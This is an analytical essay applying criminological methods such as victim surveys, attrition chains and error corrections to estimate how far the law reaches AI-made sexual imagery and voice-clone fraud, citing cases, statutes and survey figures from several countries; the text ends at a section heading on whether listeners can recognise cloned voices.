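# Measuring enforcement gaps for AI-enabled harms with the methods of criminology

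## Offences, records and the gap between them

Official crime statistics count the offences that police know about and record. They miss many others because some victims tell nobody, some never learn that anything happened, and officers leave some reports out of the record. Criminologists therefore also survey samples of the public about the crimes they have suffered, follow cases from the police station to the courtroom, and estimate hidden totals from the overlap between incomplete lists. The same methods can measure how far the law reaches two newer harms that depend on artificial intelligence.

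One AI-enabled harm is synthetic sexual imagery, meaning sexual or nude images, video or audio of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent. "Nudification" services have made this easy, since a user only has to upload a photograph of a clothed person and the software returns a fake nude. Such imagery is a form of image-based sexual abuse, which covers taking, making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic.

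The other is fraud with a cloned voice or face. In voice-clone fraud, the offender uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice, often a relative's, and persuades the victim to send money. The voice sample can come from an Instagram or TikTok clip. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites tests by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of speech produced a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. Offenders also fake faces. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call on which every colleague was fake.

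In a Minnesota case, Molly Kelley discovered around 2024 that a close family friend had used a nudification site to make sexual images of her and other women he knew, about 80 women in all, from ordinary photographs, some of them from private Facebook pages. Megan Hurley, another of the women, gave the images of herself to her local police and the FBI, and later told a committee of the state legislature that "there is no path to justice for us". Accounts differ on whether the images circulated. In the Minnesota Legislature's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*, the women describe them as permanently on the internet. The 19th's *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) places them only on the man's computer, and adds that Kelley had searched pornography sites for them. The difference matters because many laws punish sharing an image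 but not making one.

The fraud case comes from Martinez, California. In May 2026 a caller told Deborah Del Mastro that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter sobbing and apologising. Del Mastro followed the caller's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she rang her daughter, she learned that her daughter had been at work all day. Martinez police opened an investigation, but Del Mastro does not expect to get the money back. The evidence that the voice was cloned is that Del Mastro took it for her daughter's. Arshad notes that other victims may not realise that AI played any part.

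Nobody knows how many cases like these occur. In *AI crime*, an essay for the United Nations' crime research institute, Maras finds that there are no worldwide standard categories for AI crime or standard methods of collecting data on it, and that no information is available beyond criminal cases, press releases and news reports. The last point is too strong, since some surveys and complaint centres have begun to ask about AI. But their questions differ, so it is important to be clear about what each kind of figure measures.

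### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for the number of offences that occur but do not appear in official records. Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, trace the idea to a long search for a measure of how much crime really occurs in a population. States began to compile criminal statistics in the first half of the nineteenth century, and critics soon pointed out that they were incomplete. Few people worried about this for a long time. Adolphe Quetelet, the Belgian founder of modern social statistics, assumed that the ratio of known crime to all crime hardly changed, and Haverkamp (2020) explains that his influence made the dark figure seem irrelevant.

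If the ratio of recorded to total offences is constant, as Quetelet assumed, researchers can track changes in crime without knowing the true total. For example, if police record a tenth of all thefts every year, a 20% rise in recorded thefts means a 20% rise in thefts. The encyclopedia article *Statistics* likewise notes that undercounting need not be a problem for someone who accepts Quetelet's assumption.

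Official counts can mislead when the ratio of recorded to actual offences changes. Suppose 10,000 offences occur in each of two years, and the share recorded rises from 5% to 10%. The official count doubles from 500 to 1,000, although the number of offences has not changed. David Buil-Gil and colleagues, criminologists writing for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, report that the ratio varies between neighbourhoods and from year to year. It also varies by type of crime: the share unknown to police can reach 67% for criminal damage and 61% for threats. The ratio is probably even less stable for harms as new as these two, because a new law, a new reporting page or a well-publicised case can prompt reports from victims who would have kept quiet the year before.

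Victim surveys offered a way to measure crimes missing from official records. In the 1960s a US presidential commission on crime sponsored large trials in which interviewers asked people about crimes against them, and a regular national survey followed in 1972. Britain began its own in 1982. Kivivuori's *Discovery of Hidden Crime* traces the longer history of using surveys to overcome the limits of official statistics. A victim survey asks a sample of the population what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they reported them, so its total does not depend on a victim's trust in the police or an officer's decision to open a file. Most such surveys also ask whether the victim told the police, which gives an estimate of the share missing from police records. Surveys have errors too, including one that matters especially for synthetic imagery, since a respondent cannot report an image she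 does not know exists.

Biderman and Reiss also describe a dispute that continues today. "Realists" wanted the most complete count possible of the crime that takes place, while "institutionalists" held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organised, legitimate responses to it. The dispute affects how cases like the Minnesota images are counted. If researchers surveyed women about whether anyone had made a fake nude of them, they would count all the victims who knew. Police in a state where making such an image is not a crime would correctly count none of them under their own rules.

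### From offence to conviction

Between an offence and a conviction lie several steps, and cases drop out at each. The victim has to recognise that something unlawful has happened. Somebody has to report it, and the police have to record the report. Investigators then have to identify a suspect, prosecutors have to bring a charge, and a court has to convict. Criminologists call the loss of cases along the way attrition. If N is the number of offences and C the number of convictions, then

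C = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the share of offences that victims recognise, p₂ the share of recognised offences that someone reports, and p₃ the share of reports that police record. p₄ is the share of recorded offences with a suspect (close to what police call the clearance rate), p₅ the share of those that prosecutors charge, and p₆ the share of charged cases that end in conviction. The product of p₁ and p₂ is the reporting rate. If 60% of victims recognise the offence and 20% of those report it, the reporting rate is 12%.

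An invented example shows how quickly the numbers shrink. Start with 10,000 offences and a reporting rate of 12%.

| Step | Rate | Cases left | Convictions if this rate alone rose to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 12% | 1,200 | 640 |
| Recorded | 80% | 960 | 96 |
| Suspect identified | 25% | 240 | 307 |
| Charged | 40% | 96 | 192 |
| Convicted | 80% | 77 | 96 |

About 77 convictions remain, fewer than eight for every thousand offences. Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, though the two rates of 80% have no room to double, which is why the last column differs so much from row to row. The final count therefore cannot show which stage is weak. A second country with 10,000 offences would also end with 77 convictions if victims reported 48% of them, police found a suspect in only 6.25% of recorded cases, and the other rates were unchanged. A campaign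 that persuaded every victim to report would multiply convictions about eightfold in the first country but only double them in the second.

Police data alone cannot show how many offences occurred. A country with 20,000 offences and a 6% reporting rate receives 1,200 reports, the same number as a country with 10,000 offences and a 12% reporting rate. Separating the number of offences from people's willingness to report them requires outside evidence, usually a survey.

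The formula is exact for cases already counted, since each rate is a share of the cases that passed the previous step, but it is less reliable as a forecast. If reports doubled and the number of detectives did not, the share of cases with a suspect would probably fall, and the extra reports might contain weaker evidence than the ones victims already make.

The other caution is that convictions and victims are different units. In Ohio, James Strahler's case went through every step: reports to a local police department and a sheriff's office, referral to the FBI, arrest in June 2025 and a guilty plea in April 2026. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio) states that Strahler had harassed at least six women and had also made obscene images of boys from the neighbourhood. *First ‘Take It Down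 Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a sentence of 15 years. Court statistics would show one convicted defendant, while a victim survey could show six or more victims. Dividing convictions by victims requires converting one unit into the other first.

### Enforcement gaps and coverage gaps

The enforcement gap is the difference between the offences that occur and those that meet an effective legal response. Effective responses include convictions, but also removing content, refunding money and other remedies, which for many victims are more urgent. A woman whose colleagues are passing around a fake nude of her may care most about getting it taken off the site, and someone who has wired their savings to a fraudster wants the money back.

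In one Italian case, fraudsters used AI to imitate the voice of Guido Crosetto, the defence minister, and asked wealthy business owners for money, supposedly to ransom journalists held in the Middle East. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reports that investigators blocked a Dutch bank account containing nearly €1 million from one victim, the oil businessman Massimo Moratti, while two suspects were still under investigation. A count of convictions at that date would have missed this response. But freezing an account does not refund the victim, so deciding whether a response was "effective" means judging in each case whether the victim actually got something.

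Counting several kinds of response also risks counting the same offence twice. Suppose that, in the invented example, platforms removed the images in 1,500 of the 10,000 offences, and 50 of those also ended in conviction. Adding the 77 convictions to the 1,500 removals and subtracting the 50 offences counted twice gives 1,527 offences with some response. The enforcement gap is then 8,473 offences, compared with 9,923 if only convictions are counted.

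A coverage gap, by contrast, is harmful conduct that no existing offence or duty reaches, and the Minnesota case looks like one. The 19th reports that, as Kelley read the law, bans on dissemination did not apply because the man had kept the images on his own computer, the state's "revenge porn" law did not fit, and possession was no crime because all the women were adults. Even if some images had reached the internet early on, publishing them became a federal offence only in May 2025, about a year after Kelley found out. Hurley reported the case to the police, but the chain above never started because in law there was no offence. Minnesota responded with a new law against the tools. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* gives its effective date as 1 August 2026 and its maximum civil penalty as $500,000 per violation.

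### What the laws prohibit and require

The main US federal statute on synthetic sexual imagery is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), whose criminal provisions took effect on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it an offence to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online, but not to make one and keep it. A digital forgery is an intimate image that software has created or altered and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the victim did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor and the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate or harass the child or to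 gratify sexual desire. Threats to publish a forgery carry up to 18 months if the target is an adult and 30 months if the target is a minor.

The same Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process through which victims can request the removal of intimate images published without their consent. A valid request must be in writing, include a signature and contact details, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, and state in good faith that the publication was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements. David Leibert, writing for the National Association of Attorneys General in August 2025, notes that the Act gives victims no express right to sue and leaves state laws standing.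 He also reports critics' fear that platforms will delete lawful material, because the Act has no penalty for false requests and no procedure for contesting them.

England and Wales criminalised sharing synthetic intimate images before it criminalised creating them. The Online Safety Act 2023 added an offence, in force since 31 January 2024, of intentionally sharing a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state, without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The words "appears to show" extend the offence to synthetic images. The basic offence does not require a motive, but the maximum sentence rises to two years if the offender intends to cause distress or humiliation, or acts for sexual gratification.

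The creation offence comes from section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought it into force on 6 February 2026. Since then, anyone who intentionally creates a "purported intimate image" of an adult, without consent or a reasonable belief in it, commits an offence whether or not anybody else sees the result. On The 19th's account of the facts, the Minnesota man's conduct would now be a crime in England. Requesting such an image is also an offence, even if nobody makes it and wherever the recipient of the request is. Defendants have a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse, and the government must review how that defence works within two years. Only magistrates' courts can try these offences, and the maximum prison term under the rules in force at commencement was six months. Prosecutions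 for summary offences must normally begin within six months of the offence, which would have ruled out many cases where the victim learned of the image late. Parliament therefore allowed prosecutors up to three years from the offence, provided they act within six months of having enough evidence.

South Korea's law goes furthest, covering people who watch sexual deepfakes as well as those who make them. Its statute on sexual crimes already punished distributing sexual deepfakes, and making them if there was proof of intent to distribute. An amendment in force since 16 October 2024 removed the intent requirement and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing them from five years to seven. It also made it an offence to possess, buy, store or watch the material, with up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. Researchers now have more offences to count, because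 each viewer of a single video may be an offender.

Existing fraud laws cover fraud committed with a cloned voice or face. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 sets a maximum of ten years in prison for dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain money or cause a loss. The offence is complete once the offender makes the representation, even if the target never pays. US federal wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences through interstate or international communications, and carries up to 20 years in prison. A caller who pretends to be somebody's daughter commits the same offence whether the voice comes from an actor or a program. Prosecutors don't have to prove which it was under either law, so a case can go from first report to conviction without anyone recording that the voice was cloned.

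## Victim surveys on synthetic sexual imagery

Victim surveys are the most direct way to estimate N, the number of offences at the start of the chain to conviction. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, carried out in May and June 2023. It covered "deepfake pornography", defined as realistic fake pornography in which AI has swapped a performer's face for somebody else's. About 2.2% said they had been victims in some way, and 1.2% said that someone had created deepfake pornography of them.

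Six of the ten countries were European (Spain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Poland), and the other four were the United States, Mexico, Australia and South Korea. YouGov, a polling company, recruited at least 1,600 people in each country from its panels of people who have already agreed to take surveys. It set quotas so that each sample would match the country's population by age, gender and region. Where a sample did not match, the researchers weighted the answers. For the ten-country totals they also weighted by population, so an American's answer counts for much more than a Dane's. YouGov screened out bots and people who rushed through the questions, and staff read the free-text answers.

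Among people who qualified for the survey, completion rates ranged from 71% in Belgium to 89% in Australia. These rates are good, but they leave out everyone who never joined a panel. Respondents also learned the topic at the start and could leave. Umbach and colleagues think some people may have left because of their own experiences, which would make the estimates too low. The estimates could also be too high if people with experiences to report were more likely to stay.

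### How the researchers counted a victim

The 1.2% comes from a series of questions. YouGov first asked respondents whether anyone had done various things with nude or sexual images of them, including digitally altered ones, since they turned 18. People who reported an altered image then said whether it was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. The 1.2% includes only those who answered "yes" to the last question. Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out victims who were unsure or who wrongly believed that the video was not a deepfake.

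| Reported experience with deepfake pornography | Share of respondents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Someone created it | 1.2% | 0.9–1.5% |
| Someone posted or sent it | 1.3% | 1.0–1.6% |
| Someone threatened to post or send it | 1.2% | 0.9–1.5% |
| Any of these | 2.2% | 1.8–2.6% |

The rates for the three kinds add up to 3.7%, well above the 2.2% who reported any of them, so many victims reported more than one. Slightly more people reported sharing than creation, even though a video has to be made before it can be shared. The difference is well within sampling error, and some respondents may have known who sent the video but not who made it.

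Reported victimization was highest in Australia (3.7%), South Korea (3.1%) and Mexico (2.9%). Umbach and colleagues point out that South Korea and parts of Australia already had laws against such material, and conclude that laws alone do not eliminate the behaviour. That seems right, but a single survey cannot show what the rates would have been without the laws. Reported rates may also be higher in countries where public debate about deepfakes has helped more residents recognise them.

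### The same respondents, a figure ten times larger

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) used the same survey to measure image-based sexual abuse as a whole. It counted anyone who reported at least one of five experiences since turning 18, which was 22.6% of respondents.

| What someone had done, without the respondent's permission | Share of respondents |
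|---|---|
| Threatened to post, send or show a nude or sexual image of them | 14.5% |
| Photographed or filmed a nude or sexual image of them | 14.2% |
| Posted, sent or shown such an image | 12.3% |
| Stolen such an image from a device or online account | 9.7% |
| Digitally altered their face or body to show them in a nude or sexual way | 8.0% |

Most of the difference between 2.2% and 22.6% comes from counting real images. In the last row, 8.0% of respondents reported that someone had made a digitally altered image, almost seven times the 1.2% who reported a deepfake video. The 8.0% covers still pictures as well as video, and edits made by hand in ordinary photo software as well as those made with AI.

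Neither number matches what the law now tends to treat as synthetic sexual imagery. The deepfake figure is too narrow because it leaves out still images, including the fake nudes that nudification services make. If the fakes in the Minnesota case were all stills, Molly Kelley would have answered "yes" to the question about altered images but "no" to the one about video, so the deepfake figure would not have counted her. The 8.0% is too broad because it includes fakes made without AI. In 2023, the share of people whose image was faked with AI, who knew about the fake and who were willing to say so therefore lay somewhere between the two figures, which is a wide range.

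Definitions also explain part of the disagreement between studies. Umbach and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of intimate images shared without consent and found rates from 1.1% to 28.5%. Some researchers asked only about images posted online, while others included texts and emails. Some surveyed university students and others national samples. Even similar surveys produced different rates. In the ten-country survey, 14.0% of Americans reported that someone had shared an image of them, compared with about 8% in an earlier national survey.

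Asking about more kinds of abuse does not always produce a higher victimization rate. In a pre-pandemic study of people aged 16 to 64, 35.2% of Australians reported at least one of three kinds of abuse. In the ten-country survey, which covered five kinds and had no upper age limit, the Australian figure was 24.5%. Older respondents probably account for some of the difference, because victimization was much less common among them.

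The period that a question covers matters as much as the behaviour it asks about. "Since the age of 18" is a few months for some respondents and sixty years for others. Some form of abuse was reported by 32.7% of those aged 18 to 24, compared with 13.5% of those aged 65 and over, even though older people have had longer to experience it. Either the abuse has become much more common or older people have forgotten or discounted what happened to them, and probably both. A lifetime figure cannot be compared directly with a year of police records, because dividing the reports police received in 2023 by the 1.2% would set one year of reports against decades of offences.

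Between 0.9% and 3.0% of respondents, depending on the country, chose "prefer not to say" for every question about victimization. Umbach and colleagues kept them in the total and counted them as non-victims. This choice hardly affects the 22.6% figure, but it could greatly affect one as small as 1.2%, because in some countries more people declined to answer than reported a deepfake.

### Victims who never find out

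Umbach and colleagues expect victims of deepfakes to be unaware of the abuse more often than victims of older forms of image-based abuse, because the offender needs only a photograph from the internet and no contact with the victim. Someone who makes a fake for sexual gratification, or to practise with the software, has no reason to tell the victim, and people often share fakes on dedicated sites or in closed groups on Discord or Reddit. A Danish woman in the survey wrote that it was hard not to wonder whether you had "become a victim yourself without knowing it".

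Victims can report only the images they know about, so surveys probably overstate the share of cases in which the offender approaches the victim. A blackmailer has to show or describe the image to have any leverage, so almost everyone threatened with a deepfake knows about it. But a man who keeps fakes of his colleagues on his laptop may never be discovered. The ten-country survey found equal rates of threats and creation, at 1.2% each, but these figures are weak evidence of how common each one is.

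Men were about twice as likely as women to report that someone had created deepfake pornography of them (1.6% against 0.7%) or had threatened to share it (1.6% against 0.8%). The gap for sharing was smaller and not statistically significant. The higher rates among men are surprising because, by one estimate that Umbach and colleagues cite, 96% of deepfake videos online are sexualised images of female actors and musicians. The researchers suggest that men are more often targets of sexual extortion, in which the video may not appear online, and that the famous women in the online videos are unlikely to fill in surveys. In the broader analysis, they add that women may be less likely to learn that men have passed their images around privately. If so, men report higher rates partly because they are more likely to find out.

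Umbach and colleagues also note that many people do not think of themselves as victims if they felt no harm. Some respondents described their experience as trivial when asked about its effects. The question "have you been a victim?" would miss them, which is a good reason to ask about specific acts, as the ten-country survey did.

### Asking the people who make the images

Offenders know about images that their victims may not have discovered, so researchers can also survey people about their own offending. In the ten-country survey, 1.8% of respondents admitted creating deepfake pornography of someone, sharing it or threatening to share it, and 1.0% admitted creating it. The combined rate was highest in the United States (2.6%) and lowest in Belgium (0.3%).

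Combining this with the victims' answers gives a rough idea of how many victims the survey missed. About 1.0% of adults said they had made a deepfake, and 1.2% said someone had made one depicting them. The two figures are close, as they would be if each maker had targeted one person. But one maker can target many people, as the man in the Minnesota case did. If the makers in the survey had each targeted three different adults in the same ten countries, about 3.0% of adults would have been victims, and the 1.2% who said so would be 40% of them. With ten targets each, the 1.2% would be 12% of victims.

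This is only an illustration, because the survey did not establish how many people each offender had targeted. Some targets would have been celebrities or children, whom a survey of ordinary adults misses, and two offenders may have chosen the same person. Offenders also have an obvious reason not to admit what they did, which would make the true number of unaware victims higher. Researchers could ask offenders how many people they targeted, which would be more useful than a more precise count of victims.

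A newer study led by Umbach, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse: Perpetration and consumption across three regions*, in the journal Computers in Human Behavior, focused on offenders. It covers 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, about 2,400 in each. The market research company Sago recruited them from its online panels. Respondents answered questions about photographs as well as video, including how many times since turning 18 they had "posted, sent, or shown" a fake or altered sexual image of another adult without permission. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, summarises the results for the news site PsyPost.

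Overall, 3.2% of respondents admitted creating AI-generated sexual images without consent, sharing them or threatening to share them. The rates were 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The simple average of those three is 4.1%, so the combined figure must be weighted heavily towards the United States, the largest country. The British rate is nearly double the combined figure and is the better one to use for Britain.

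The researchers separated AI from other methods better than in 2023. A further 1.4% of respondents had done the same things with altered images that did not involve AI, 0.5% were unsure whether AI was involved, and 0.3% had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. A victim of this last kind of threat may well tell a survey, honestly but wrongly, that a fake of her exists.

The two surveys are weak evidence of a trend because the later one included still images and used a different company's panel. The broader definition should have raised the reported rates even if behaviour had not changed. The Australian rate did rise, from 2.4% to 3.5%, but the American rate was 2.6% both times, which is hard to interpret. The 2023 survey also contained a discrepancy. In the questions on offending, 1.0% of respondents admitted creating deepfake pornography. The survey separately asked the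 28.1% of the sample who knew at least a little about deepfake pornography about their own behaviour, and there only 0.6% of all respondents said they had made it of an ordinary person.

Surveys can also ask offenders about their motives, which bear on how many victims find out. In the three-country study, people who had created images most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, and those who had shared them most often said it was for fun or as a joke. Only 22% of creators and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of creators and 20% of sharers did it for money. Most targets were current or former sexual partners. People experimenting at home have little reason to let the target know, unlike those trying to ruin a reputation, who usually need other people to see the images.

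### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

Surveys miss some victims and count some people who are not victims. The second error is minor for common experiences but can dominate the estimate for rare ones. A survey question's sensitivity is the share of victims it detects, and its specificity is the share of non-victims it correctly excludes.

Let p be the true share of victims. The share of respondents who answer "yes" is then made up of the victims whom the question detects and the non-victims who say "yes" by mistake:

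observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to three figures from the ten-country survey, assuming that each question detects 80% of true victims.

| Specificity | Deepfake created (observed 1.2%) | Any altered image created (observed 8.0%) | Any image-based abuse (observed 22.6%) |
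|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| 0.995 | 0.9% | 9.4% | 27.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| 0.985 | below zero | 8.3% | 26.9% |

At a specificity of 0.985, 15 in every thousand non-victims would wrongly report being victims. Among 16,693 respondents, that would produce about 250 false reports, but only about 200 people (1.2%) reported being victims. The corrected estimate is therefore negative, which means the assumed specificity must be wrong. False reports cannot exceed all reports, so, sampling error aside, the specificity of this question was at least 0.988. If it was between 0.988 and 1, the true prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 1.5%. The same error rates barely change the estimate for image-based abuse as a whole.

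False reports can come from careless clicking, answering yes as a joke, misunderstanding what a deepfake is, or counting something that happened before the age of 18. YouGov's checks should have removed some of these. The question order also helps, because a careless respondent had to say "yes" to an altered image, then to a video and then to a deepfake to be counted. These steps exclude real victims who are unsure, so the design increases specificity but reduces sensitivity. That is probably a good tradeoff for an experience this rare.

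The Belgian results offer a partial check on false admissions of offending. Only 0.3% of Belgian respondents admitted any offence with deepfake pornography, so at most 0.3% can have done so falsely. If respondents elsewhere were as careful, most of the admissions in the ten-country total of 1.8% would be genuine. However, careless answering may vary between countries as much as offending does.

The rate of false "yes" answers may also differ between men and women. Suppose that 0.7% of men, the same share as of women, really had been the subject of a deepfake. If another 0.9% of men said yes as a joke, the male figure would reach the observed 1.6%. There is no evidence that this happened, but an error of under one man in a hundred would be enough to produce the gap. The finding that men are victims more often should therefore carry less weight than its statistical significance suggests.

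The corrected rate also depends heavily on how many victims don't know about the image. The 80% sensitivity in the table is reasonable only if N counts just the victims who know. If N counts everyone depicted, sensitivity must be multiplied by the share who know. If 30% know (an invented figure) and 80% of those say so, sensitivity falls to 0.24. The observed 1.2% then implies a true rate of 5.0% with perfect specificity, or 3.0% with a specificity of 0.995. False positives could plausibly lower the estimate from 1.5% to below 1%, and unaware victims could raise it to 5%, so the 1.2% is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

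Researchers could measure false reports by conducting detailed interviews with people who answer "yes" and checking how many cases hold up. Missed victims are harder to count because that requires an independent list of people who were depicted, which seized computers sometimes contain. If police identify eighty women from the files on one man's computer, the share who already knew they had been depicted would be a figure that surveys cannot provide, although a single offender's victims would not be typical of all victims.

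### The new question in the Crime Survey for England and Wales

National victim surveys have stronger samples than online panels, though panels are quick and cheap. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) produces the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which interviewers visit people aged 16 and over at home. Respondents answer the questions on sexual offences privately, without the interviewer asking them aloud. Those questions had hardly changed since 2004 and did not cover intimate images. In October 2025 ONS replaced them with a set that includes one question on the sharing of intimate images and another on being sent an intimate image.

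ONS developed the questions over about two years. In June 2023 it surveyed organisations that use its data on sexual offences, and 14 of the 16 that replied wanted more data on online abuse. It then tested wording on 53 people between July 2024 and April 2025. Two focus groups, one of male victims and one of female victims, discussed the old questions and the language they would use themselves. Three rounds of cognitive interviews followed, in which researchers check how people understand a draft question and work out their answer. ONS interviewed 15 victims in the first round and 10 in the third. Verian, the company that runs the survey, interviewed 20 members of the public in the second.

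Several of the problems affect sensitivity and specificity. In the first round, participants had trouble distinguishing in-person exposure, online exposure and image-sharing, so they could report one experience in the wrong category or in two. Some included events from before they were 16, and others overlooked the time limit. By the last round, participants understood the question on image-sharing, though some thought it should also cover filming or photographing without consent. ONS did not add this. It had already ruled out voyeurism because victims are often unaware of it and someone else reports it. Much the same is true of secretly made fakes. ONS also left out the creation of fakes, because it was not yet an offence at the time of the research.

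The new survey has two advantages over the ten-country one. It asks about the last 12 months as well as the whole period since age 16, so analysts will be able to compare its estimates with a year of recorded offences. It also asks, separately for each type of offence, whom the victim told.

In the first results, ONS estimates that 2.1% of people aged 16 and over, about a million people, experienced some form of sexual victimisation in the year to March 2026 (2.8% of women and 1.4% of men). This ranges from rape and unwanted touching to indecent exposure and the sharing or receiving of intimate images, and the October 2026 bulletin does not yet break the total down by offence. If the survey is accurate, fewer than 2.1% of adults knew that someone had shared an intimate image of them that year, whether real or synthetic, because victims of image-sharing are only part of the total. The next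 edition of ONS's *Sexual offences in England and Wales overview*, provisionally due on 11 March 2027, is the most likely place for a breakdown.

Victim surveys may still not yield a separate estimate for synthetic images. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a single category for image-sharing and none for fakes. If a small share of adults report image-sharing and only a fraction of those images are synthetic, any estimate will rest on very few respondents, and a specificity of 0.995 would be far too low.

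Sample quality is also a concern. ONS put the survey's preliminary response rate at 48% for the year to March 2026, up from 42% three years earlier but well below the 64% before the pandemic. The survey also excludes people in student halls of residence, which is a small omission for most crimes but a larger one for intimate images, because about a third of people under 35 in the ten-country survey reported some form of abuse, far more than in older groups.

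Children are missing from all the figures so far. The ten-country and three-country surveys asked about events since the age of 18, and the Crime Survey's new questions start at 16. ONS now runs a separate online survey of children aged 10 to 15, sampled from National Health Service records. In its first results, ONS (2026) estimates that 12% of those aged 13 to 15 had received at least one sexual message in the previous year. This is a much wider category than synthetic sexual imagery, since a sexual message need not contain a fake picture of the child who receives it, or any picture at all. ONS planned to add questions on crime victimisation in autumn 2026. It is also testing an online survey that asks people aged 16 to 25 about abuse in childhood, and aims to publish first results by the end of the financial year.

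## Victim surveys on fraud, and whether victims can tell that AI was used

The Crime Survey for England and Wales has covered fraud for much longer than intimate images, and its fraud figures are comparable back to the year ending March 2017. The Office for National Statistics estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. Fraud makes up nearly half of the 9.7 million incidents in the survey's headline measure of crime. The bulletin does not include an estimate of how many of these frauds involved AI.

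### How the Crime Survey counts fraud

The fraud questions, unlike those on sexual offences, are part of the face-to-face interview. They cover the 12 months before the interview. Interviews for the latest estimate took place between July 2025 and June 2026, so the frauds they recorded happened between July 2024 and May 2026. New methods therefore show up in the estimate slowly. If voice-clone calls had suddenly become common in January 2026, half of the interviews would have been too early to record the increase.

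The survey leaves out student halls, care homes, prisons, tourists and businesses. A survey of this kind would miss the Hong Kong company that lost money to a fake video call, and a care-home resident who sent money to a caller imitating a grandson's voice.

The Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, the latest with detailed results, including those in which the victim lost nothing. About 3 million involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. A full refund is an effective legal response, so the enforcement gap for fraud is much smaller than it appears from conviction figures alone. But refunds vary by type of fraud. Among frauds with a loss, victims recovered everything in 85% of bank and credit account frauds, 48% of consumer and retail frauds, and 40% of the rest. Someone who wires money to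 a caller, as Deborah Del Mastro did in California, is probably less likely to get it back than someone whose card details were stolen.

Analysts sort the incidents into bank and credit account fraud, consumer and retail fraud, advance fee fraud and "other", and a cloned voice could be used in any of them. The detailed results do allow a rough upper limit on the number of frauds that began with a cloned voice on the phone. In 79% of incidents the victim had no contact with the offender. Where there was contact, it began with a telephone call in 39% of cases. About 340,000 frauds (4.2 million × 0.21 × 0.39), or 8% of the total, therefore began with a call. This limit does not cover frauds that began on social media and moved to a call later, or cases where the fraudster played the cloned voice to the victim's bank.

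### The American survey

The US equivalent is the Supplemental Fraud Survey, a set of questions that the Bureau of Justice Statistics added to its national victim survey in 2017. Morgan (2021), in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, reports that 3.0 million people aged 18 or over (1.25%) had been victims of financial fraud in the previous 12 months.

This figure is not comparable with the British one because it counts people instead of incidents, and only people who lost money. It also covers seven kinds of fraud, such as fake charities, fake prizes and goods that never arrive, but not the misuse of somebody's bank account or card, which the bureau measures in a separate survey on identity theft. Bank and credit account fraud makes up 2.8 million of the 4.5 million British incidents, so the American figure leaves out most of what the British one counts.

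The American survey shows more clearly how much the estimate depends on the definition of fraud. Morgan gives five estimates, from 3.9 million victims if everyone who said "yes" to an opening question is counted to 1.9 million under the strictest test. Most of the difference comes from goods and services, where a victim can't easily tell a fraud from a bad seller. The estimate for "relationship and trust" fraud, which covers fake romances and people posing as friends or relatives, is 155,190 under all five definitions, but its standard error is 32,300, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 92,000 to 218,000.

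Within that group, 45,440 Americans had lost money in a year to someone posing as a family member. This figure is the closest thing to a baseline for voice-clone fraud, because it dates from before convincing clones were cheap and easy to make.

There is no later figure to compare it with, as the most recent results on the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Fraud Survey (SFS)* page are still those for 2017. Cantor, Giambo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements* that the 2017 interviewers did not ask what methods the fraudsters had used. They tested new questions for the bureau after a 2022 law required it to measure cybercrime. The new questions for the fraud survey cover how victims first found out about the fraud, how the offender contacted them in relationship and trust cases, and whether they paid in cryptocurrency, but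 none is about AI.

### Can listeners recognise a cloned voice?

Adding a question about AI to a fraud survey would be simple if victims knew whether it had been used. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether listeners can tell real voices from synthetic ones, and most of the results suggest that they often can't.

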